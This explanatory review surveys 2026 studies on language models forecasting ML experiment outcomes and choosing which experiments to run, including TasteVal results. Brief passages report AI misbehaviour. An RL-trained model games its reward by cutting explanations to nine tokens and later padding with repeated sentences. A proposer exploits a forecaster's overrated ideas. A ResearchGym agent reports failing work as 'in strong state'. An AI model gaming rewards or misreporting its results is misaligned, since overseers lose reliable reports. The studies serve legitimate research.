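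The changes in the models' reasoning during this training are more revealing than the scores. One model, which had started without any examples, stopped explaining its answers. Its responses shrank to nine tokens, just enough to earn the rewards for the right format and the right answer. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another model's explanations grew shorter and often became superficial. For example, it might prefer an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

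The table compares the models on all three tests, using strict accuracy.

| Model | Written reasoning after training | Leaderboard pairs | Wen and colleagues' pairs | Pairs outside NLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | none | 20.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Trained to name the winner | none | 77.1% | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | disappeared | 72.7% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Examples from papers, then reinforcement learning (DAPO method) | coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% | 48.4% |
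| Examples from papers, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO method) | often superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% |

Explicit reasoning doesn't seem to have helped these models judge unfamiliar ideas. On both of the last two tests, the model with coherent explanations did worse than the one with superficial explanations. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, it also did worse than the model that had stopped explaining itself. The models seem to be recognising patterns, and they may produce a coherent explanation alongside the answer without using it. GPT-5 did gain a little from reasoning, with its score on the leaderboard pairs rising from 57.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 61.1% at the highest.

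The patterns can be fairly specific. Mule and colleagues describe an audio model that ranked at the top of one sound-classification leaderboard and much lower on another. Their forecaster correctly favoured the model on the first but not on the second, so it wasn't just applying a fixed rating of the method. Human experts may also judge ideas using patterns they can't explain. But a laboratory that wants to use such a forecaster on its own research would have to check its accuracy there, because the forecaster's explanations don't reliably show when the patterns stop working.

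## How well can models predict the size of a machine learning result?

Bansal and colleagues tested five language models, and the best one's predictions accounted for about half the variation in how much 269 ideas changed a program's score. The size of a predicted gain can change which experiment a laboratory runs. Suppose a forecaster expects a larger gain from an experiment that costs ten times as much as the alternative. If the predicted gains are 1.1 points and 1.0, the laboratory should probably still run the cheaper experiment. If they are 20 points and 1, the expensive one may be worth the money. Numerical forecasts also let researchers check afterwards whether a forecaster predicted the large effects.

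### Eight Kaggle tasks

The ideas were changes to programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. For each task, Bansal and colleagues started with a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard, so that changes could either raise or lower the score. Three language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each proposed and implemented four changes to this program, then two further changes to each of the four new versions. This produced 288 ideas across the eight tasks. The researchers dropped 19 because a run failed or a forecaster gave no usable number.

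They asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. The harmful ideas had to be changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, with no deliberate bugs and no hint of the expected result.

Five models then predicted the score after each change. They received the task, the current program and its score, the description of the idea and the exact edits to the code. To compare tasks with different units, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. On this scale, +1 is an improvement of one standard deviation.

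| Model | R² | Slope of forecasts against results | Average result for a forecast of +1 | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

The models differ much more in R² than in how often they predict the right direction. One reason is that a forecaster can get many directions right by recognising which ideas were meant to harm. On average, ideas meant to help raised the score 67% of the time, and ideas meant to harm failed to raise it 81% of the time. A forecaster who knew only each idea's purpose would therefore be right at most 74% of the time, about as good as GLM-5.3 and better than Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this, so it must have used more than the purpose of each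 idea. All five models did better once the researchers left out changes of less than 0.25 standard deviations, whose direction may be due to chance.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a tabular data task to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so a few large results can determine these scores.

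### One forecast that was right and one that was wrong

In the Random Acts of Pizza competition, a program has to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a new input that shows whether the data names the person who gave the pizza. A named giver presumably means the request succeeded, so this input nearly reveals the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and Kimi K3 predicted a fall of 0.54. The actual improvement was 2.75.

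Predicting this correctly depended more on understanding what the data meant than on understanding how models learn. The competition is old and public, so a model's training data could have included discussion of this input. Because the effect was so large, this single idea accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the pizza results.

Claude Opus 5.5 got the sign of one result wrong on the dog breed task. The researchers had asked GPT-6 Astra for a harmful idea, and it proposed making regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, ten times stronger in the simple classifier that provides the neural network's starting point. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

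The proposal's argument for a stronger penalty was sensible. The classifier had 2,048 overlapping inputs and few labelled photographs of each breed, so it could easily fit noise, and a stronger penalty helps prevent this. But too strong a penalty stops a classifier from learning real differences between breeds, and it is hard to tell from the code alone whether a program's penalty is too weak or too strong.

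### Do models underestimate large effects?

Every slope in the table is below 1. Bansal and colleagues conclude from this that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5.

Even an ideal forecaster underestimates the largest results, because part of what made them large was unpredictable, so low forecasts for those results aren't necessarily too cautious. Suppose two ideas look equally promising, but one will gain 2 points and the other nothing. The best forecast for each is 1 point, which is too low for the successful idea and too high for the other.

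A laboratory deciding what to run knows the forecast but not the result, so it needs the average result for a given forecast. The two slopes are related by a simple formula:

slope of forecasts against results × slope of results against forecasts = R²

For Claude Opus 5.5, dividing the R² of 0.49 by the first slope of 0.61 gives the second slope of 0.80 in the table. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same R² would have a second slope of 1 and a first slope of 0.49. By this standard, all five models predicted changes that were too large. GPT-4's predictions of effects in social science experiments were also too large.

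Chance differences between runs also flatten the first slope. If they caused a fifth of the variation in the results, a forecaster who knew the true effect of every idea would still get a slope and an R² of 0.8.

### More reasoning and more context

The main results use each model's highest reasoning setting. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and by about 0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

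Bansal and colleagues also varied what the models could read. The three strongest models did worse without the code edits. Adding a summary of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Claude Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

If an idea's result depended on who implemented it, no forecast from a description could be reliable. To test whether it does, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement the same 66 ideas on three tasks. The two results were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other for 58 ideas, and identical for 25 of those. The large differences came from failed runs and from open-ended instructions, such as to add extra data without specifying which. In one kind of failure, a program hit its own time limit, stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction.

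The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. Their forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08), after adjusting for each model's general optimism and the other models' predictions.

### How far the results apply

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how high an R² a perfect forecaster could reach on their test. Their test also includes deliberately harmful ideas, which make a high R² easier to achieve than on a shortlist of ideas that all look good. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated some of the experiments in their own prediction test to measure how well a perfect forecaster could do on it.

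The models gave a single number for each idea, without a range, so the study can't show whether they can identify their less reliable forecasts. Language models may be able to do this in economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that their ranges contained the true effect about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

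There were no human forecasters either. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, made a small comparison between people and models on a different problem, which was to predict GPT-4's or GPT-4o's score on a benchmark from a description of the benchmark. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts and were off by 19.6 points out of 100 on average. If they had guessed the average score every time, they would have been off by 21.7. GPT-5 had a smaller error than the students on the same questions, and was off by 14.8 points on a larger set of results from 2025. The students did only slightly better than a constant guess, which suggests that people also find it hard to predict the sizes of results, although estimating the difficulty of a test isn't the same as estimating the effect of an idea.

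The Kaggle programs had to finish within 15 minutes, whereas an AI laboratory most needs forecasts for long training runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language model training directly in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. In one experiment, they trained a small model 72 times, and in half of the runs they froze the part that represents individual tokens from step 150 onwards. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw a description of what would happen and only the first fifth of each run, before the freeze began. Both correctly identified the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the training error by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116.

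This estimate is impressively close, given that the curves didn't yet show the change's effect. But all 36 pairs test the same change with different settings and random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would judge 36 different ideas.

### Do records of past experiments help?

The models in the Kaggle study had no record of what had already worked on a task, which a laboratory would usually have. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records help. They used 2,653 experiments that took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and covered nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, teaching a model to write code and making a model run faster. Each setting has its own starting model, budget and scoring method.

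Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each new change, first without records of past experiments and then with them in its prompt. Wang and colleagues gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes, while ridge regression fits a linear formula to the records. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, which measures how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the results. The two columns cover different groups of five settings, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

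| Forecaster | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In a familiar setting, simple methods with local records ranked changes slightly better than a language model relying on general knowledge, but they did much worse in a new setting. Claude Opus 5 with records did best in both, probably because it could work out which past results were relevant.

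Muon is a method for updating a model's weights during training. Variants of it had mostly helped in other settings, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that one would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035, presumably because it could read the starting recipe.

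Records from other settings were less useful for predicting the size of a gain. They reduced Claude Opus 5's average error by only about 7%, and in one of the five settings the error grew. Records from the same setting reduced it by 30% to 90%. A change may well help two models by very different amounts, so experience with one model can show that an idea is promising for the other, but not how much it will help.

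Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in one setting, training a model with 100 million parameters. The worst forecaster with records had a correlation of 0.64, slightly higher than the best without them (0.62). Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. This setting probably favours records, since even the nearest-neighbour method reached 0.78, which suggests that many new changes resembled old ones. In the code-writing setting, where only 34 records were available, adding them raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

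Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit when models forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error by 39%. Letting models run code and search the literature helped much less. A numerical method given the same three runs did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so for smooth training curves, having data from related runs seems to matter more than being able to read a description.

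A forecaster that relies on records of past experiments can become less accurate as the ideas it rates change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose ideas that a forecaster would rate highly. With a fixed set of 100 records, the forecaster's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% to 37% during training, and it increasingly overestimated the gains. When the researchers periodically ran the highest-rated ideas and added the results to the records, accuracy stayed above 60%.

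### Training a forecaster on past runs

A laboratory can also train a forecaster on its records instead of putting them in a prompt. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks, and on the results of running them. More than half of the programs had crashed. The trained model, also called MLE-World, reads a program and predicts what it will print, including any error message and the final score.

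On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, as judged by another language model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without MLE-World's training, matched 41.1% of the time. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data matched only 28%, so MLE-World had learned more than which programs look alike. It was least accurate on programs that ran out of time. Predicting a timeout requires estimating the running time from the size of the model and the data, whereas an invalid line of code is visible in the program.

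MLE-World predicted the score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that reported one, compared with 18.6% for DeepSeek. Much of this advantage comes from knowing what scores are normal for a task. Guessing the task's median past score, without reading the program, was right 55.2% of the time. The 5% margin is also too wide to test whether a model can tell if a change helps. If a change raises a score from 0.80 to 0.82, a forecast of 0.79 counts as correct even though it predicts a drop.

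On three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of training, MLE-World's lead over DeepSeek in predicting output shrank from 37 percentage points to 11 (53.3% against 42.1%). DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting whether a program would crash and with what type of error. Some of what MLE-World learned about programs therefore carried over to new tasks, but much of its advantage depended on having been trained on the same tasks.

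Zhao and colleagues trained their own forecaster, a model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 8,727 public runs. It matched the best general-purpose models at predicting how the training error would fall. On reinforcement learning, where the curve to predict is a noisy reward, it was slightly worse than assuming that the reward would stay at its last value, and adding more public runs, most from other kinds of training, made its predictions much worse.

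## Does choosing experiments by forecast save compute?

In the two best-controlled studies, AI agents that chose their experiments by forecast needed 35% to 46% less training compute to match the final results of agents without forecasts. The agents in these studies write machine learning programs, run them and build on the ones that score well. To choose by forecast, the agent writes several candidate programs, a language model predicts which is best, and the agent runs only that one. Replacing runs with forecasts altogether can save even more compute, but then no run can correct a wrong forecast.

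### Predict, then verify

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 895 programs that AI agents wrote for 26 Kaggle tasks. Pairing programs for the same task gave 18,438 comparisons. For each pair, a language model reads the task, both programs and a written report on the data, then predicts which program will score higher on a hidden test set. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%, while always choosing the more complex program was right on 50.8%.

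On a smaller set of pairs, adding the data report to the code raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. In one case, the report showed that a task had only about 5,500 examples, and the model correctly chose a simple ensemble of decision trees over a large neural network that was likely to overfit.

Running both programs doesn't always identify the better one either. An agent can't see the hidden test set, so it scores its programs on validation data, which it sets aside from the training data. The program with the better validation score also did better on the hidden test 72.2% of the time. A forecast therefore improves on guessing by about half as much as real runs do, and it takes seconds instead of hours.

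Zheng and colleagues then added the forecaster to AIDE, an agent that searches for good programs by repeatedly modifying earlier ones. Their version, ForeAgent, writes ten modifications at a time, compares them in pairs, counts only fairly confident forecasts and runs the winner. They call this a predict-then-verify loop because the agent checks each chosen program with a real run before building on it.

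ForeAgent and AIDE each had 12 hours for each of five scientific tasks, with three attempts per task. ForeAgent converged about six times as fast as AIDE and finished ahead of 73.9% of human contestants on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. But about four fifths of this gain in ranking came from one task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs. ForeAgent did better on one other task, slightly worse on another and the same on the remaining two.

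ForeAgent's advantage also disappeared when it ran its top two candidates in each round instead of one. Its average fell to 64.2%, which is worse than AIDE with no forecaster. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy validation scores, but with only 15 attempts per version, chance could explain much of it.

A sixfold saving is also more than an accuracy of 61.5% would suggest, since in the selection model, choosing from ten ideas with that accuracy is worth about two random runs. Measuring the gain in time may exaggerate it, because an agent can spend hours on tiny improvements late in a search, and a slightly better agent may pass the first agent's final score many hours earlier. The individual steps give more direct evidence that the filter works. AIDE's attempts to improve a program raised the hidden test score 30% of the time, compared with 53% for ForeAgent's.

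### Research preference models

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) report a larger test with a clearer comparison in *AI Research Preference Models*. They ran each version of their agent ten times on each of 20 research tasks, giving each run 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. At every step the agent wrote 15 candidates. A research preference model, a language model that predicts which candidate is most promising, then compared them in a knockout tournament. It could also read earlier programs and their scores. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, so the gain couldn't come from using a stronger model as the judge.

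On the scale in the table, 0 is the worst score any agent got on a task and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chooses what to run | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By forecast | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By forecast, after short pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 | – |

The last row is an upper bound, not a practical method, because Foster and colleagues counted only the compute for the run the agent kept. Forecasting alone achieved 42% of the possible gain, and adding pilot runs raised this to 70%.

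These shares are close to what the selection model predicts, which is that a forecaster gets a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect choice. In a separate test on pairs of programs, GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time without pilot runs and 78.5% with them, which implies ρ of 0.44 and 0.78. The match may be partly luck, because the pairs came from other tasks and left out near-ties, and an agent's final score depends on many choices in a row.

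The improvement is modest for any single attempt. A random attempt with forecasts beats a random attempt without them on the same task about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% interval is barely above 50%. Judging the candidates took 0.66 of the 24 hours, and counting that time lowers the score for forecasting alone from 0.711 to 0.708.

In a pilot run, a second agent has about five minutes to try simplified versions of the candidates, for example with less data or fewer passes through it. This time counted towards the 24 hours, so the agent with pilot runs started slowly and overtook the others later. Longer pilots brought diminishing gains, with accuracy at 82.8% after 30 minutes and 84.0% after four hours. Pilots were less reliable when they used only part of the data or dropped the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training.

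Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove a result that helps to explain why five minutes of real training can be worth more than extra reasoning. Suppose that, given everything the forecaster can read, one program has a 70% chance of beating the other. No forecaster can be right on more than 70% of such pairs, however large it is or however long it reasons. Across many pairs:

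highest possible accuracy = average chance that the likelier winner wins

A forecaster can get closer to this limit by reasoning better, but raising the limit requires new evidence, and even a small pilot run provides some.

### The confidence cliff

A filter that works well at the start of a project may fail later. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied the logs of agents trying to improve the code behind 39 published papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agents' changes helped. From the sixth round on, only 43% did, and the average gain from a successful change had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%. Good choices matter more at this stage because most runs are wasted.

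Ji and Ding asked three language models to choose between pairs of proposed changes, without telling them what the agent had already tried. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. Early in a project, 82.8% of these consistent choices were right. After three or more successful changes, only 56.9% were right, yet the models chose consistently on a larger share of pairs (85%, up from 76%). Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff.

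Showing the models a few past attempts that resembled each candidate, with a note of whether each had worked, restored accuracy. Late in a project, 83.5% of verdicts were then right. On the late pairs where the models gave a verdict both with and without these examples, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 82.5%, so the gain isn't explained by the models also giving fewer verdicts. Showing the entire history worked less well, at 70.8%, presumably because most of it was irrelevant to the choice.

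Similar attempts are informative partly because a failed change can suggest one that will work. In one project, lowering the weight decay, a form of regularization, from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps improved the model each time. A simple rule of avoiding anything close to an earlier failure would have rejected the increases too. That rule was correct on about half of the late pairs where it applied.

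The logs don't show whether accumulated successes cause the sharp drop, since late changes may be harder to judge for other reasons. But the memory test used the same late pairs, so differences in difficulty can't explain why memory helped.

Ji and Ding also tested the filter in live projects of 100 training runs each, with five attempts per version. Their main task was to improve Nanochat, a small language model, with 30 minutes for each run.

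| Version of the agent | Improvement on Nanochat |
|---|---|
| Proposes one change and runs it | 7.1% |
| Proposes five and runs the first | 6.9% |
| Proposes five and chooses by forecast | 8.4% |
| Also remembers similar attempts (Rehearse) | 10.7% |

Extra ideas helped only once the agent had a way to choose among them. On two other tasks, Rehearse matched the one-idea agent's 100-run result after 54 runs (image classification) and 63 runs (time-series forecasting). It finished ahead in nine of the ten attempts on those tasks.

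The comparison counts training runs but leaves out the compute used for judging. Choosing among five changes takes 20 calls to a language model. These calls probably use little compute compared with a 30-minute training run, but they could cancel the saving when experiments are very short.

### When a forecast replaces the run

Lee and colleagues went further and replaced almost all of the runs with forecasts. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 of the pairs from Zheng and colleagues. It was right on 79.4% of the test pairs, and on 71.5% of those in which neither program had appeared in training. General-purpose models scored between 53% and 62%.

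They then used ForeCritic in AIDE and a similar agent, ML-Master, so that these agents ran only the program they finally submitted. They also replaced ForeAgent's original forecaster with ForeCritic. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Average scores changed by at most 0.01 for AIDE and ML-Master, and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for ForeAgent.

When Lee and colleagues used a fast but less accurate forecaster, which picked the better program in 56% of pairs, all three agents finished with lower scores. Such a forecaster could still help slightly in deciding what to run first, but it is a poor substitute for running the programs, because the validation scores from running them identify the better program about 72% of the time.

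Generating more candidates is an inefficient way to make up for poor forecasts. Using a bell-curve model, Lee and colleagues calculate that a forecaster with 61.5% accuracy would have to choose from 907 candidates to do as well as one with 79.4% accuracy choosing from eight.

ForeCritic learned from the hidden test scores of other programs for the same 26 tasks, which may be why it was right more often than validation scores are. A laboratory working in a new field might not have such scores to learn from. ForeCritic also learned only to pick winners, which is sometimes the wrong aim. Lee and colleagues give the example of one program that always scores 0.60 and another that scores 0.61 51% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but the first is clearly the better choice.

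### Forecasts as a training reward

Forecasts can also replace runs while a model is learning to propose experiments. In reinforcement learning, every proposal the model writes needs a reward. Lin and colleagues estimate that using real runs to measure these rewards would take 25,600 training runs and cost more than $16 million for one proposer. Wen and colleagues had already suggested using a forecaster to supply the reward instead.

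*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write data science code. The system runs steps that need little compute, such as inspecting a table, and uses a language model to predict the output of steps that need a lot, such as training a model. This made reinforcement learning about 14 times as fast, and the resulting agents still performed competitively.

However, DSWorld was right on only 51.8% of the pairs from Zheng and colleagues, barely better than guessing. It was far better at predicting whether a program would run without crashing (95%) and what kind of error it would produce (92%). An agent can probably learn to write working code from such a reward, but it may learn little about which of two working ideas is better, so the large saving in compute is weak evidence about taste.

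Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose changes to how language models are trained, a task closer to research taste. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the proposals, and GPT-6 Sol used records of real experiments to predict how much each one would help. The project used 200 real runs and cost about $56,000, including the reinforcement learning.

The researchers then ran the trained model's proposals on new tasks. For standard language models, the proposals reduced the prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Before training, Qwen's proposals had increased it by 0.008. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, which had supplied the rewards for training, reduced it by 0.007. But the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57% of the research situations tested, and 39% of its proposals still made results worse.

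### Ideas the forecaster overrates

Training a model against a forecaster makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the list of ideas changes during training. When the forecaster overrates an idea, the model gets a high reward and proposes more ideas like it, which the forecaster overrates too.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the forecaster predicted that a change to Nanochat's optimizer, the method that updates its weights, would bring a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on their normalised scale. A real run showed a drop of 1.46. When the forecaster's records stayed fixed, this change's share of the proposals for Nanochat rose from 30% to 79% during training.

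By the end of training, the fixed forecaster was right on only 37% of pairs, so the reward was, on balance, pushing the model towards the worse proposals. Testing the forecaster on ordinary ideas before training would not have predicted this.

The remedy is to keep updating the forecaster's records with real runs of the highest-rated proposals, which Lin and colleagues did three times during training. After the first update, the share of Nanochat proposals with the faulty optimizer change fell to 8%. These runs also took little compute compared with running every proposal. In the second half of training, 69 real runs supported rewards for more than 14,000 proposals.

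Checking the highest-rated proposals produced an average gain of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for checking random ones. A version with no checks, which instead started with 100 extra records, reached 0.015. A forecaster can therefore still be a useful reward without updates, at least for a while. Random checks oddly did worse than no checks, and the gaps between these versions may be partly noise.

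Overrated ideas should be less of a problem for agents that use forecasts only to filter ideas, because the proposer isn't trained to get high forecasts and each chosen idea is then tested in a real run. In tests on past projects, Foster and colleagues found that larger pools of candidates led to better choices. If badly overrated ideas had been common, larger pools could have made the choices worse.

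Real runs only help if the agent compares the results with what it expected. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research, describes an agent that kept predicting success for its method of training another AI system. The system was earning an average reward of about 17, while the existing method earned 3,395, but the agent called its work "in strong state" without comparing the two. When results are poor, agents in these tests tend to blame the settings or the length of training and keep tuning a method that doesn't work.

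## Do better forecasters direct research better?

TasteVal measures how well AI models direct experiments and how well they predict the results. The best model directed experiments better than human experts, but the models' forecasts closed only half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. Newer models are better at both, but that isn't enough to show that better forecasts lead to better research.

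### How TasteVal works

The model or person under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words for the Coder to run. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is a human expert or a model, and it isn't told which. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder or tell it how to write the code. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next.

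Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them. In *Import AI 476*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark (2026) lists their subjects as choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling people's preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only time when the chip is in use counts towards the 40 hours, so thinking between experiments doesn't use them up.

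Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. This baseline is demanding because a model's score reflects all its attempts, not just its best. But the experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected between five and six descriptions per attempt in the best expert attempts, compared with about one for every two attempts by Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected descriptions were too vague. Rejections use no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back.

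### Measuring taste in compute

The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the tested researcher needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The comparison uses the highest score that both reached, which is the final score of whichever finished lower. Any improvement a model makes beyond the expert's final score therefore doesn't count. OpenAI's o1 finished below the expert and has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert baseline needed about 7% of o1's compute to match o1's final score.

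A single baseline works poorly for models much better or worse than the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with one of three baselines (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5). They use models that fall between these baselines to estimate how the baselines compare with one another. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore combines its advantage over Claude Opus 5 with an estimate of how Claude Opus 5 compares with the experts.

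The table shows some of the results. On the final-score scale, 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the expert baseline.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
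| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

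The separate Coder could hide some of a model's ability, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, so the split made no detectable difference.

### A recent acceleration in one measure

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with many variations in method and data, each time on randomly resampled results. The break in the trend appeared in at least 82% of the samples under every variation, including one that dropped the two newest models.

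Final scores show no such break. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with a 95% interval of 8.4 to 29.8.

A small difference in final score can correspond to a large difference in compute multiplier, because progress usually slows late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.5, while one that reaches 1 in the same time has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is twice as high. Similarly, in the actual results, Claude Opus 5.5's final score is 13% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, and its compute multiplier is 2.7 times as high.

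This effect may explain part of the acceleration. As models approach the experts' level, they enter the flat part of the experts' curve, where a small gain in score corresponds to a large increase in compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, which removes much of the flat part, the recent doubling time lengthened. But it stayed within the original interval for budgets of 10 hours or more, so the acceleration doesn't depend entirely on the last hours of a run.

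The multiplier is still useful to a laboratory that is short of compute. But when the multiplier doubles every three months, the compute that models need to reach a given result halves every three months. Their final results improve much more slowly.

### Predicting the same experiments

For the prediction test, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four of the tasks. People proposed some of the experiments, and models proposed the rest. The forecaster reads the task, a description of the new experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. It then predicts the new experiment's validation score, which is the score the Researcher sees during the run.

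An error of 0.01 might be trivial on one task and large on another, so they compare each error with the usual change in that run:

scaled error = size of the forecast error ÷ average change between consecutive earlier scores

For example, suppose the first three scores in a run are 3.50, 3.40 and 3.44, where lower is better. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07. If a forecaster predicts 3.38 for the next experiment and the result is 3.345, the error is 0.035, and dividing it by 0.07 gives a scaled error of 0.5. A forecaster who repeated the last score, 3.44, would have a scaled error of about 1.4. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each scaled error at 2 before averaging, so that a few absurd forecasts can't dominate.

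Over the whole set, predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Predicting the best score so far lowers this to 0.561, probably because researchers tend to build on their best result.

Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each, with new random seeds. They calculated that someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. The real floor is probably higher, because this estimate doesn't include slight differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

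The models' error is about 0.41, almost twice the noise floor. They have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor. If the baseline is instead the stronger naive rule of predicting the best score so far, they have closed about 43% of the gap.

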